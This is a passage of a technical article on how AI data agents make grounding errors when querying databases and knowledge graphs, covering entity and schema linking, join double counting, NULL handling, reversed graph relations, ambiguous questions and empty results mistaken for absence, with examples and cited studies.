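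Models don't see the names in a company's private graph during training. To simulate this, Li, Dhal and colleagues tested five Claude and Gemini models on a public vocabulary before and after renaming it. The models had to match column names from cancer studies to 736 standard fields in a US government data catalogue. This task belongs to the next step, schema linking, but it also draws on memory of names seen in training. The models were right 83% to 90% of the time with the original field names. Accuracy fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when every field was given a new name with the same meaning. Three of the five models could reproduce at least 80% of the original names without seeing the list. A good score on public data may therefore overstate how well an agent will do on a company's own records.

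An agent that relies on a remembered identifier can make a mistake even when the identifier exists. In Chethan's aerospace factory, S4 is the bonding station, while in the drug factory it is the station that compresses tablets. An agent that carried S4 over from one factory to the other would get real records about the wrong station, rather than an empty result that might reveal the mistake.

### Obscure names

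Even with search, a model can make more errors matching rare entities than common ones. Pengpun and colleagues paired a small Qwen model with a search of English Wikipedia. The model read texts with pictures in five Asian languages and gave the title of the English article for each marked name. It was right 87.9% of the time overall, compared with 81.1% for the previous best system. Its error rate was 8.4% on common entities and 31.1% on rare ones.

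An entity counted as rare if it fell in the bottom 5% on any of 15 measures, such as page views, the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and the number of statements about it in Wikidata. The bottom groups for different measures shared only 37% of their members on average. India's withdrawal of banknotes in 2016, for instance, has a thorough Wikipedia article but little structured data.

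Choosing a neighbouring concept, as with *Islamic family law*, made up a larger share of the errors on rare entities (8.7%) than on common ones (3.0%). Because the overall error rate was also higher for rare entities, this mistake happened about ten times as often with them.

These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the scoring accepts only the exact title, and about 28% of the 841 errors involved the format of the name or a variant title. But the model had a passage of text and a picture to work from, while an agent looking up a customer may have only a name.

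Reasoning at length made no significant difference on rare names unless the model could also search. Adding search to the reasoning model raised its accuracy by 19 percentage points on the entities with articles in the fewest languages. For a version that didn't reason, keyword search helped with some kinds of rare name but lowered overall accuracy by about five points. Pengpun and colleagues think this version ran too many searches without evaluating the results, which then overrode answers it could have given without searching.

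In 72% of the errors, the right article never came up in the search. Japanese newspapers, for example, shorten "the United States" to the single character 米. The model treated it as a surname and searched for "Mi surname", but never for the United States. In another 23.5%, the search found the right article but the model rejected it.

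## Understanding what the tables and relations mean

Once an agent has found Acme Ltd in the data, it has to work out which column records what the customer has paid. This step is called schema linking. An agent can choose a column that exists but misunderstand what it records.

The orders table has two plausible columns for "paid", `billed` and `received`. An agent that chooses `billed` adds 120 and 50 and gets 170, the amount the supplier asked Acme Ltd to pay. Acme Ltd has paid only 150 and still owes 20 on order O1. The agent can't tell which column is right from the names alone. `billed` sounds reasonable because people pay bills, and `received` could refer to goods instead of money.

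A database rejects a query that names a nonexistent column, such as `paid`, so the agent can try again, but it gives no warning when the agent misunderstands a column that exists. *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (Estévez, Espejo-Moreira et al., 2026) tested 13 models on ALeRCE, a database of astronomical observations with 25 tables and 304 columns. When a query failed to run, the system gave the model the reason and let it try once more. For Claude Opus 4.6, this fixed nearly every failure except queries that ran out of time. Retrying didn't help when a model confused two columns with similar names, because those queries ran normally.

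Estévez and colleagues don't count these confusions separately from other errors of meaning. Choosing the right columns was only part of the difficulty, because getting the rows right also takes correct joins and filters. On the ten medium-difficulty test questions, Claude Opus 4.6 returned all the right columns 72% of the time, but exactly the right rows only 44% of the time.

### What a schema leaves out

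A schema often omits the units of its columns. *MCI-SQL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a column called `money` that holds whole numbers. The schema doesn't show the currency, or whether the amounts are in dollars or cents, so an agent could report a total 100 times too large.

Codes can be just as obscure. In Contoso, a sample retail database from Microsoft, every sale has a promotion number, and number 1 means "No Discount". An agent that counts every sale with a promotion number as discounted will include all the full-price ones. Rumiantsau and Fokeev used Contoso to test how well models write queries, and found several other problems of this kind.

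The Contoso dataset has one table for online sales and another for sales through all channels. By convention, "sales" means online sales in this dataset, but nothing in the schema shows that. Columns can overlap too. Wang and colleagues point out that large databases often store the same data in several tables under different names, and also contain columns that look alike but differ slightly. Their system runs queries to find out which columns are duplicates, then adds this to a fuller description of each column. With GPT-4o, the fuller descriptions raised accuracy from 66.6% to 69.4% on BIRD's development questions, which are separate from its final test.

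An agent also needs to know what one row stands for. Contoso's inventory table has a row for each product in each store on each day, showing how many were in stock. If a store had five bicycles in stock every day for three years, adding up the daily counts would give about 5,500 bicycles. Models that saw only the schema often added up the counts this way, and their totals were roughly 1,000 times too high.

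The schema doesn't show how recent the data is. Contoso's records end on December 31, 2009, so when a question mentioned "last quarter", models counted back from the current date and found no records.

Finally, companies define ordinary business words in their own ways. One data team might define "revenue" as online sales minus cancelled orders, while another includes every channel. "Active user" is just as ambiguous. Some of the similar tables at OpenAI include logged-out users and others don't, and some cover only traffic from ChatGPT's own services, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. An agent that uses the wrong table will get a believable number for a different group of people.

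### Misreading a graph's relations

Knowledge graphs have similar gaps. Several relations can mean nearly the same thing. In *CypherBench*, Feng, Papicchio and Rahman (2024) found at least six relations in Wikidata for when something started, including "inception", "publication date" and "date of first performance". For a play, the last two could be years apart. Units vary too. Some heights are in centimetres and others in feet, so an average of the unconverted numbers would be meaningless.

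The choice of relation can greatly change an answer. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) describes an agent that was asked how many unique authors have written science fiction novels, using DBpedia, a graph built from Wikipedia. The benchmark's query used the relation `literaryGenre` and returned 2,892. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, used `genre` and got 1,116. The paper treats both queries as defensible because the two relations cover overlapping but different sets of works. Some of the gap may also arise because the benchmark's query counts an author once for every matching book, while the agent's counts each author once, as the question asked.

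Including the schema in the prompt doesn't always help a model choose the right relation. *KG2Cypher* (2026) reports that models given the schema can still confuse a relation for an episode's place in the broadcast order with one for the number of episodes.

An agent can also read a relation backwards. Feng and colleagues turned parts of Wikidata into 11 smaller graphs and wrote more than 10,000 questions about them. Models had to answer in Cypher, the query language of the graph database Neo4j, which draws each relation as an arrow. One question asked for the newest subsidiary of the Coca-Cola Company. The relation `subsidiaryOf` points from a subsidiary to its parent, but the model drew it the other way. In simplified form:

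```text
Correct:   (subsidiary) -[:subsidiaryOf]-> (Coca-Cola)
Reversed:  (Coca-Cola) -[:subsidiaryOf]-> (subsidiary)
```

The reversed query looks for companies that own Coca-Cola.

The best model in 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 61.6% of the test questions correctly. Feng and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers each from GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and reversed relations were among the frequent errors in both samples. A model they used to reword their questions in plain English made the same mistake, sometimes confusing companies that are subsidiaries with companies that have subsidiaries. This suggests that the difficulty isn't only with Cypher's notation.

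Models still often get the direction of a relation wrong when a question involves many relations, according to *VeriCypher* (2025). Chen and Ozsoy (2026), in *CypherGuard*, show why software can use the schema to correct only some of these errors. The relation `directedBy` always runs from a movie to a person, so software can detect and fix a query that has it backwards. But `subsidiaryOf` connects one company to another, so both directions fit the schema.

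For these cases, their system runs the query and, if it returns no rows, reverses the arrows and runs it again. It keeps the reversed query if that returns any rows. This could introduce a new error. If a company has a parent but no subsidiaries, the correct query returns nothing, while the reversed one returns the parent, which the agent could then report as a subsidiary. CypherBench is unlikely to reveal this error because its questions come from patterns with at least one match in the graph.

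Ignoring a relation's direction can also give a wrong answer. Chen and Ozsoy describe a graph that stores most diplomatic relations twice, once from each country's side. A query that counts Germany's partners without specifying a direction counts most of them twice. The schema doesn't show this duplication, so their system measures how often a relation has a matching one in reverse. For diplomatic relations, the figure was 95.2%.

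On CypherBench, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.8% by itself and 94.7% with the whole system. The system also gives the model worked examples and written rules, and repairs misspelled names, so only part of the gain comes from fixing directions. Chen and Ozsoy say most of the remaining errors are queries that run but return the wrong rows.

An agent also needs to distinguish classes from instances. On Wikidata, "instance of" links a particular thing to its kind, and "subclass of" links a kind to a broader kind. *Star Wars* is an instance of "film", while "animated film" is a subclass of "film". If an agent asks only for direct instances of "film", it will miss any film recorded only as an instance of "animated film". It can avoid this by following one "instance of" link and then any number of "subclass of" links.

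Even a careful query can return wrong results because Wikidata's contributors often confuse "instance of" with "subclass of", as *WiCleanData* (2026) notes. Many entries are both classes and instances, and *Diagnosing and Mitigating Semantic Inconsistencies in Wikidata's Classification Hierarchy* (2025) identifies genes and proteins as a particular problem. If an agent miscounts genes because contributors misclassified them, that is a data error, not a grounded error.

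### Writing the meanings down

A company can fill these gaps with a semantic layer, a written statement of what its metrics and columns mean. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) defines it more strictly, as a formal mapping from business concepts to the database's tables and columns. One line defining "paid" as the sum of `received` would be enough for the Acme question.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev distinguish two forms: a document that goes into the model's prompt, and software that turns requests for defined metrics into SQL and rejects requests for undefined ones. Their April 2026 benchmark tested the first form on three leading models of the time.

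The researchers wrote 100 questions about Contoso, ranging from simple totals to questions with ambiguous business terms. Each model answered every question twice, once with only the schema and once with the schema plus a document of about 9,000 characters. The document, written by an analyst who knew the data, listed which table to use for each kind of question, the formulas for common metrics, and quirks such as the promotion code. The models had one attempt at each query, with no tools and no chance to see the result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged whether the rows matched those from a reference query. The researchers dropped one question because its reference query ran out of memory, which left 99.

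| Model | Correct, schema only | Correct, with document | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 22 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.5% | 68.7% | 30 | 8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45.5% | 68.7% | 27 | 4 |

Each model gave 31 or 32 wrong answers with the document, compared with 49 to 54 without it. The document made far more difference than the choice of model, and Sonnet with the document did much better than the larger Opus without it. The models also made a few new mistakes with the document, as the last column shows. Some of the improvements and new mistakes may be due to chance, since each model answered only once under each condition.

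Many of the remaining errors involved calculations that the document didn't cover, such as percentiles and correlations. Rumiantsau and Fokeev think adding more definitions would fix these errors, but they didn't test this. The paper's title describes it as a benchmark of hallucination, but the paper doesn't report a separate hallucination rate.

The size of the gain may not carry over to other companies. The test used one retail database, and Rumiantsau and Fokeev work for Cube, which sells semantic layers. The analyst hadn't seen the final questions, but Rumiantsau and Fokeev acknowledge that someone writing with no knowledge of the benchmark might have included less of what the models needed. One of the models being tested was also the judge. Rumiantsau and Fokeev argue that any bias would affect both conditions equally, which seems reasonable for the gains but less so for comparisons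 between models.

A bigger limitation here is that the models were not working as agents. Rumiantsau and Fokeev briefly mention an internal experiment in which an agent with tools had access to equivalent knowledge and did no better than a model with only the schema. They give no details, but Zhang, Tsang and colleagues (2026), in *OGDA*, also warn that an agent may ignore an ontology supplied to it. Their system makes the agent read a file's description before it can use the data.

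A model may follow some of the definitions in its prompt and neglect others. In *GROUND* (2026), models given approved definitions calculated every metric as defined, but on 35% to 47% of questions they broke the rules about which rows the user could see. A manager allowed to see only one region's sales could get the whole company's total.

Software can enforce more of the definitions. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) describes QUVI, an agent that learns about a database only through its semantic layer. By February 2026, QUVI had scored 94.15% on Spider 2.0-Snow, a demanding test based on company databases. That score also reflects its underlying model, Gemini 3 Pro, so it doesn't show how much the layer contributed. The layer can't express every query, and the agent usually writes the final SQL itself using the column formulas the layer provides, so it can still make mistakes at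 that step.

### When the definitions are wrong

Writing these definitions by hand takes time. Feng and colleagues spent about four hours on the schema for each of their 11 graphs, none of which had more than eight kinds of entity and 12 kinds of relation. OpenAI has 70,000 datasets and can't easily do that for all of them, so its in-house agent gets part of its information from the code that produces each table. According to The Decoder, the descriptions update automatically when the code changes. Code can show that a table leaves out logged-out users, but not whether the company wants to count them as "active".

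Written definitions can also contain mistakes. BIRD supplies hints with its questions, each a sentence of background knowledge, and these raised GPT-4's accuracy from 35% to 55% and human experts' accuracy from 72% to 93%. But Rumiantsau and Fokeev cite audits that found about 7% to 10% of the hints missing or incorrect. Published ontologies also sometimes contradict their own data.

In the astronomy study, Estévez and colleagues gave the models notes with the converted dates that a question needed, because ALeRCE stores dates as a running count of days. One note printed in their paper gives August 17, 2024 as day 60173, but that is the number for August 17, 2023. The correct number is 60539. The error may exist only in the printed example, but a model that relied on the note would search the wrong year.

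A wrong definition can be worse than none, because it makes the error consistent. If the supplier's semantic layer defined "paid" as the sum of `billed`, every agent that followed it would report 170, so a user who compared their answers would not find the error.

Agents can write the definitions themselves. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, one agent proposes what the fields in a collection of files mean and another tests each proposal against the data. On KramaBench, a set of 104 analysis tasks over about 1,700 files, the system scored 73.0 with the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, compared with 62.2 for the best rival method. With GPT-6 Luna, the lead was smaller, 53.0 to 49.7.

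Zhang and colleagues caution that a pattern in the data doesn't by itself establish what the data means. In the supplier's three orders, for instance, `received` is never larger than `billed`. That fits either payments or the value of goods delivered so far, so an agent would need to check the documentation or ask someone at the supplier which is right.

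## Building a query that asks the right question

An agent can find the right customer and column and still report a wrong total if it combines them incorrectly in a query. Many of these mistakes happen because the query adds up the wrong rows or counts a row the wrong number of times.

### How a join turns 150 into 250

Suppose the user asks, "How much has Acme Ltd paid for the orders we've shipped?" Both of Acme Ltd's orders have gone out, so the answer is still 150. To check which orders have gone out, the agent adds the shipments table to its query:

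```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.received)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.id
JOIN shipments ON shipments."order" = orders.id
WHERE customers.name = 'Acme Ltd';
```

(The column name "order" needs quotation marks because ORDER is also an SQL keyword.)

Because O1 went out in two shipments, it appears twice in the joined rows:

| order | received | shipment |
|---|---|---|
| O1 | 100 | H1 |
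| O1 | 100 | H2 |
| O2 | 50 | H3 |

`SUM` then returns 250. The agent uses the right customer, column and join conditions, but it reports 100 more than Acme Ltd has paid.

The agent only needs to know whether each order has a shipment. `EXISTS` checks that without adding any rows:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.received)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.id
WHERE customers.name = 'Acme Ltd'
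  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM shipments
              WHERE shipments."order" = orders.id);
```

This returns 150. If the user had asked only how much Acme Ltd has paid, the agent should have left out the shipments table.

The simpler `SUM(DISTINCT orders.received)` adds each different amount once. It also gives 150 here, but only because the two orders brought in different amounts. If each had brought in 100, it would return 100 instead of 200.

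The faulty query returns the correct answer, 300, for Acme Inc. because order O3 went out in a single shipment. A developer who tested the query on that customer first would find nothing wrong with it.

Karayannidis (2026), in *Pipeline Denotational Design*, calls this kind of double counting a fan trap and warns that tests on small samples miss it for the same reason. In one example, a revenue table has a row for each customer, sales channel and date, and a units-sold table has a row for each customer, product and date. A query joins them on customer and date, then totals revenue and units. If a customer buys three products through two channels in one day, the join produces six rows, so the query counts the revenue three times and the units twice.

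A table's "grain" is what one row represents. *Grain Theory* (2026) defines a fan trap as a join whose result has a finer grain than one of the joined tables. In the Acme query, each row of the orders table represents an order, but each row of the joined result represents a shipment. The paper's remedy is to total each table to the level of detail the answer needs before joining them.

Counts go wrong in the same way as sums. In an example from *GROUND*, a car dealer's database has several lines for each repair order, one for each piece of work. `COUNT(*)` on the table of lines counts the lines, while `COUNT(DISTINCT repair_order_id)` counts the orders. `DISTINCT` is safe on identifiers because no two orders share one, but it is not safe on amounts, which orders may share.

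A join can also lose rows that have no match. If Acme Ltd had paid for O2 in advance and O2 hadn't shipped, the join would drop its 50 from the total. That is correct for a question about shipped orders but wrong for one about all payments. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) describes a model that lost schools it should have kept when it joined a table of schools to a table of test scores. A `LEFT JOIN`, a kind of outer join, fixed the error.

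### Filters, averages and dates

Databases mark a missing value as NULL, which SQL can treat in surprising ways. Suppose Acme Ltd places a third order and a clerk leaves `received` blank until the money arrives. `AVG(received)` skips the blank and stays at 75, although Acme Ltd has paid an average of 50 per order. The filter `WHERE region <> 'North'` also leaves out every customer with no region on file, because SQL treats a comparison with NULL as unknown rather than true.

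Some databases store missing numbers as zeros, which the agent may need to exclude from its query. Zhu and Choi (2026), in *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering*, found a reference query that calculated the range of basketball players' body mass index without excluding missing weights and heights. A player with a recorded weight of 0 has an index of 0, so the range starts at 0. The corrected query adds `WHERE weight > 0 AND height > 0`.

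But a zero can also be a real value. In *Cost-Aware Optimization for Agentic Query Execution*, Nie, Xia and colleagues (2026) had an agent compare its successful and unsuccessful attempts and write rules for itself. One rule was never to filter out zero or missing numerators when ranking by a rate, because they represent the lowest rates. For example, a school where nobody passed an exam belongs at the bottom of a ranking by pass rate. No single rule fits both cases, so the agent has to find out what a zero or a blank means in that column.

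Averaging ratios can also give the wrong answer. Suppose someone asks what share of its bills Acme Ltd has paid. It has paid 150 of 170, or 88%, which is what `SUM(received) * 1.0 / SUM(billed)` returns. (Multiplying by 1.0 stops some databases from discarding the fraction.) `AVG(received * 1.0 / billed)` instead averages 83% for O1 and 100% for O2 and returns 92%, because it gives the small order as much weight as the large one.

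An agent may also choose a calculation that only resembles the right one. *Both Ends Count!* (Eizaguirre, Tissen and Sánchez-Artigas, 2026) describes a test in which agents had to find the year with the most Formula 1 races. The correct query ranks years by `COUNT(round)`, the number of races, but Claude Opus 4.5 wrote one that used `MAX(round)`, the highest race number. The two values match if the table has every race of the season, but differ if an early race is missing. The question came with a hint that mentioned `max(round)`, so the error was not entirely the model's.

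Questions about the most or the least of something often have more than one answer. If the user asks which order went out in the fewest shipments, the correct answer is both O2 and O3, with one each. A query ending in `ORDER BY COUNT(*) LIMIT 1` returns only one of them, and the result doesn't show the tie. *TAHOE* (Chen, Song and Li, 2026) gives this as a typical mistake with questions about a "top product".

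A query can return the wrong rows if it sorts them incorrectly before applying `LIMIT`. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) describes a Formula 1 database that stores lap times as text. `ORDER BY time DESC` compares these times character by character, so it ranks an 11-minute lap as faster than a two-minute one. The slowest laps in the original data were all short enough to hide the error, so Jin and Zhu had to add an 11-minute lap to expose it.

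Queries over date ranges often omit the last day. Jin and Zhu found four human-written reference queries that used `BETWEEN TO_TIMESTAMP(start_date) AND TO_TIMESTAMP(end_date)`. The function turns a date into midnight at the start of that day, so a report for July 1 to July 31 leaves out almost everything that happened on July 31. Time zones can also cause errors. Many databases record times in UTC, in which 8 p.m. on December 31 in New York is already January 1, so a filter such as `WHERE paid_at < '2026-01-01'` would put that evening's payments in the wrong year.

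Sometimes a question implies an exclusion that it doesn't state. *GROUND* gives the example of revenue from repairs that customers paid for themselves, where an unfiltered `SUM(amount)` also includes warranty work and the dealer's own repairs. Refunds cause a similar error if the supplier records them in a separate table, because `SUM(received)` still includes the refunded money. Jin and Zhu found five questions about Californian schools whose reference queries lacked the filter `rtype = 'S'`, which separates schools from school districts. The column's description had called it "unuseful".

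A filter can also apply to the wrong part of the query. Suppose the user wants Acme Ltd's largest payment, and the agent writes `received = (SELECT MAX(received) FROM orders)` next to the filter for Acme Ltd. The inner query covers every customer and returns 300, which Acme Inc. paid. No Acme Ltd order has that amount, so the full query returns nothing instead of 100. *SDE-SQL* (2025) calls this an inconsistency of scope between the inner and outer queries.

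A related mistake can go unnoticed, depending on the database engine. To total the payments from both Acmes, an agent might write `customer = (SELECT id FROM customers WHERE name LIKE 'Acme%')`. The inner query returns two customers, but the equals sign allows only one. PostgreSQL stops with an error, but SQLite uses only the first value, as *SQLens* (2025) points out. If that is C1, the total is 150 instead of 450.

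Models may learn some of these habits from their training examples. SQL experts working with Zhu and Choi checked about 2,500 training examples from BIRD and corrected the query in 52% of them. A model trained on uncorrected examples used `DISTINCT` properly in only five of the 30 problems that required it.

Training by trial and error can reward the same habits. The usual method rewards a model whenever its query returns the same result as the reference query. As in *SpotIt*, Zhu and Choi searched for other data on which the two queries would return different results, and they found it for 32.8% of the rewarded queries. One of these queries averaged item prices when the question called for a customer's average order total. It was rewarded because every order by that customer contained only one item.

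### Paths and conditions in a graph

Knowledge graphs have their own version of the wrong join. To get from the thing named in a question to the answer, a query follows a path of relations, and the agent can choose a path that leads somewhere else. Take the question "In which country was the director of *Titanic* born?" On Wikidata, the right path runs from the film to its director, then to the director's place of birth, and then to the country of that place:

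```sparql
?film wdt:P57/wdt:P19/wdt:P17 ?country .
```

This path leads to Canada, where James Cameron was born. The much shorter path `?film wdt:P495 ?country` leads to the film's country of origin, the United States. Both paths return a country, so the wrong answer looks as suitable as the right one. *StressEval* (2026), a method for generating hard test questions, lists "path confusion" among its error patterns and describes it as a false path that is shorter than the true one.

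*Reward on Path* (2026) examines the failures of one question-answering system on two test sets. Somewhat under half of those failures happened because the system didn't find the reference path. In the rest, it found the path, but the model still didn't get the complete answer from it.

A query can also follow the right path but omit a condition. The earlier query for George Lucas's Star Wars films would return everything he directed, including *American Graffiti*, if it lacked the pattern that limits results to the series.

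A SPARQL query, like a SQL query, can fail because a condition is in the wrong scope. Suppose the user wants the longest Star Wars film that Lucas directed. If an inner query first picks the longest film in the series, it returns *The Last Jedi*, which Rian Johnson directed. The outer query then keeps only films that Lucas directed, so it returns nothing.

Graph queries can double count too. If the supplier stored its records as a graph, a query that matched each Acme Ltd order with its shipments would count O1 twice and again return 250.

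SPARQL has different query types for different questions. `ASK` returns true or false, while `SELECT` returns a list of matches. In one case from the error analysis in *SPARQL-LLM* (2025), the model wrote a `SELECT` query where the reference query used `ASK`.

### Sorting the faults

*NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the errors in machine-written SQL into nine categories and 31 subcategories. It covers only queries that run. The table applies the categories to the supplier's data. The user's question is how much Acme Ltd has paid, unless the table gives another.

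| Category (subcategories) | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute (3) | Wrong, missing or extra column | Sums `billed`: 170 |
| Table (5) | Wrong, missing or extra table, or a faulty join | Joins shipments: 250 |
| Value (2) | Wrong value or format in a filter | Looks for "Acme Limited": nothing |
| Operator (2) | Wrong comparison, or AND and OR confused | Uses `billed > 120` for "orders of at least 120": misses O1 |
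| Condition (4) | Missing, wrong or needless filter | Leaves out the customer's name: 450 |
| Function (7) | Wrong calculation, date handling or conversion | Uses `AVG` instead of `SUM`: 75 |
| Clause (2) | Missing or needless grouping or sorting | Groups by order: 100 and 50, with no total |
| Subquery (3) | Missing, mismatched or incomplete inner query | Seeks Acme Ltd's largest payment among all customers' orders: nothing |
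| Other (3) | Faulty `DISTINCT`, wrong sort order, or a query beyond repair | Counts distinct orders when asked for shipments: 2 instead of 3 |

Value errors are mostly entity linking errors, while attribute errors and some table errors are mostly schema linking errors. Most of the rest are mistakes in constructing the query.

Liu, Shen and colleagues built a test set with these labels from BIRD questions. They removed questions with faulty reference queries, then had three systems write queries for the rest. The set has 1,019 correct queries and 999 incorrect ones. Two doctoral students labelled the errors separately and agreed well (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). A query can have several labels.

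The categories describe which part of the SQL needs to change. This helps with repairs but can put errors with the same cause in different categories. Double counting, for example, has no category of its own, so an annotator could label the query that returns 250 as having an unnecessary table or as missing a subquery, depending on how they would fix it. The labels also miss some queries that are right only on the current data. Liu, Shen and colleagues count these as errors, but they identified incorrect queries mainly by comparing results on that data.

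In *Exploring the Semantic Gap in Agentic Data Systems*, a workshop paper from the VLDB database conference, Mahmud and Kandogan (2026) gave a GPT-4o agent 236 requests about finance, staffing and public safety, then read the SQL queries it wrote. They judged that 153 of the queries ran but didn't capture what the request meant, and grouped these into five classes by the idea the agent had failed to put into SQL.

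In "comparative grounding" failures, the agent turned a relative idea into a fixed number, such as `amount > 10000` for "unusually large withdrawals". In "process reasoning" failures, it checked a single moment instead of a pattern over time, such as `balance < 0` for "recurring overdrafts". In "role confusion" failures, it used a number as evidence for something the number doesn't measure. When asked for the most demanding jobs, for example, it ranked them by how often each appeared in the data.

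"Quantitative reasoning" failures were faulty calculations. To find the intersections with the highest fatality rate, the agent ranked them by total deaths, which favours busy intersections. To calculate the total repaid on a loan, it added the loan itself to the sum of the instalments, which already repay the loan. In "policy grounding" failures, the agent made up its own threshold where an outside rule applies, such as the rule on which transactions a bank must report.

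Some of these are plain errors. A count of deaths isn't a rate, and a loan is repaid only once. Others are more debatable. For unusually large withdrawals, Mahmud and Kandogan suggest a cutoff of two standard deviations above the average. This takes account of the other withdrawals, but the user still didn't choose it. If a bank's reporting rule isn't in the data, the agent can't work it out, so it should ask for the rule or describe the results as "transactions over 50,000" instead of "reportable transactions".

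### When a question has two right answers

A question can be ambiguous even when every name in it is clear. Suppose the supplier's manager asks, "How much do our customers pay on average?" The three orders brought in 450 altogether.

| Reading | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Average per order | `AVG(received)` | 450 / 3 = 150 |
| Average per customer | `SUM(received) * 1.0 / COUNT(DISTINCT customer)` | 450 / 2 = 225 |

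Neither query contains a mistake. Someone planning deliveries might want the first figure and someone setting a budget for finding new customers might want the second, but both could ask in these words. *AmbiSQL* (2025) gives a simpler example, "Which city is the largest one?", where "largest" could refer to area or population.

The 250 for Acme Ltd, by contrast, is wrong under any sensible reading of the question, because it counts a payment once for every shipment.

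Choosing a reading without telling the user is harmless if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. Before Acme Ltd placed order O2, for example, both averages were 200. *Probing Ambiguity* (2026) treats a question as ambiguous only if two valid readings return different results on the actual data. One agent proposes a reading, and a second has to find a different one. The system then runs both queries and asks the user only if the results differ. *AskWise* (2026) also checks whether the results agree before it asks.

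This works for a single answer but is riskier for a query that someone saves and runs again. On a dashboard, the two averages would have been equal until O2 arrived and then differed without warning, at 150 and 225.

When the readings give different answers, the conversation or the company's written definitions may still show which one the user meant, as the conversation could with the two Acmes. An agent that then silently uses the other reading makes an error. Chen and colleagues point out that the right reading can also depend on who is asking. Their system stores competing interpretations of the same phrase and can keep some for particular users, but they haven't yet tested how well it learns from users' corrections.

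If nothing settles the meaning, either figure is defensible, but "Customers pay 225 on average" could mislead a manager who wanted the average per order. "The average is 225 per customer, or 150 per order" is true whichever one the manager had in mind, and is only a few words longer. Giving both figures is often better than stopping to ask, especially when there are just two readings and both queries take little compute.

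When a request has more possible readings, or a long report depends on the choice, it makes more sense for the agent to ask the user. But the agent first has to notice the ambiguity. In tests reported in *Beyond Correctness* (2026), an agent found an average of only 2.6 of the 3.6 ambiguities annotators had marked in each task. Forcing it to ask more questions helped, but inefficiently. The paper's own system has the agent explore the data and write a ranked list of questions. The agent can drop a question that turns out to be unnecessary, but it can't submit its final query while any remain open.

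An agent shouldn't ask about things it can look up. The documentation may specify whether `received` is in dollars or cents, but only the manager knows which average they want.

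## Empty results and filters that are silently ignored

When a faulty query returns nothing, the agent may claim that something doesn't exist or didn't happen. This mistake is called a false absence. Chethan's factory agent made it with BOND-1, the station identifier it had invented.

The supplier's tables can produce the same error. In a conversation about Acme Ltd, the user asks, "How much has ACME paid us?" The agent copies the name as the user typed it:

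```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.received)
FROM orders
JOIN customers ON orders.customer = customers.id
WHERE customers.name = 'ACME';
```

No customer has exactly that name, so `SUM` has no rows to add. PostgreSQL's manual warns that the result in this case is "null, not zero as one might expect". The agent reads the NULL as zero and tells the user that Acme Ltd has paid nothing, when it has paid 150.

The result alone doesn't reveal the mistake. The table compares the wrong name with two hypothetical customers, one that has never ordered and one with a single order whose `received` column is still blank.

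| What the query asks for | Wrong name, 'ACME' | Customer with no orders | Customer with one blank payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of orders | no rows | no rows | one row |
| `COUNT(*)` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `SUM(received)` | NULL | NULL | NULL |
| `COALESCE(SUM(received), 0)` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both imaginary customers have probably paid nothing, but `SUM` returns the same NULL for them as for the wrong name. An agent that tidies its output by using `COALESCE` to replace NULL with another value also removes the only hint that something was missing.

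*Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that many of the models' faulty queries ran normally but returned only zeros, NULLs or no rows, often because the models lacked information about the values in the database. Human-approved test sets also contain such queries. *LLMSQL* (2025), a corrected version of the test set WikiSQL, repaired reference queries that returned nothing because of mismatched capital letters.

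### From "no rows" to "none"

An empty result shows that there are no such items only if the system interpreted the query correctly, the values in the filter exist, and the data is complete.

An agent can mistake a failed query for one that found nothing. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has zero capacity because the facility database timed out. It proposes that agents record an "empty match", where the lookup worked but found nothing, separately from a "lookup error", and never turn either into zero by default. Even when a query runs, some systems ignore the parts they don't recognise.

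In the Acme example, the database ran the query correctly, but the value 'ACME' doesn't exist in the `name` column. Kaplan described a similar problem in the 1970s in *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, imagining a user who asked a database which students had failed a course, whether anyone had failed it and how many had passed. The database answered "Nil", "No" and "Zero" because the course hadn't been given. Each answer was correct, but the user could still believe the course had taken place until they asked whether it had.

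Kaplan's system, CO-OP, handled an empty result by running the parts of the query separately to find which were empty. For the Acme question, an agent using this method would search the customers table for 'ACME' before looking at any orders. The search would return nothing, and the agent could then say that it found no customer by that name.

The data can also be incomplete. *GenSPARQL* (2026) describes a graph of the 2026 football World Cup that contains players and teams but no playing positions, so a query for the positions of Argentina's players returns nothing. In *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), a system found the right Wikidata item for the book *Writers & Lovers* and queried its publisher, but Wikidata didn't list one. An agent that concluded the book had no publisher would be wrong, but this would not be a grounded error, because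 the source didn't contain the right answer.

Sometimes all three premises hold and the correct answer is "none". *Memo-SQL* (2026) gives the example of a search for customers who spent more than 1,000 on electronics at a service that has just launched. The paper criticises a rival system's test procedure for discarding every query that returned nothing, since this assumes that a correct query always returns a result.

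### Closed and open worlds

A missing record means "no" only if the database is assumed to be complete. *On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) distinguishes this closed-world assumption, under which a fact that doesn't follow from the database is false, from the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown.

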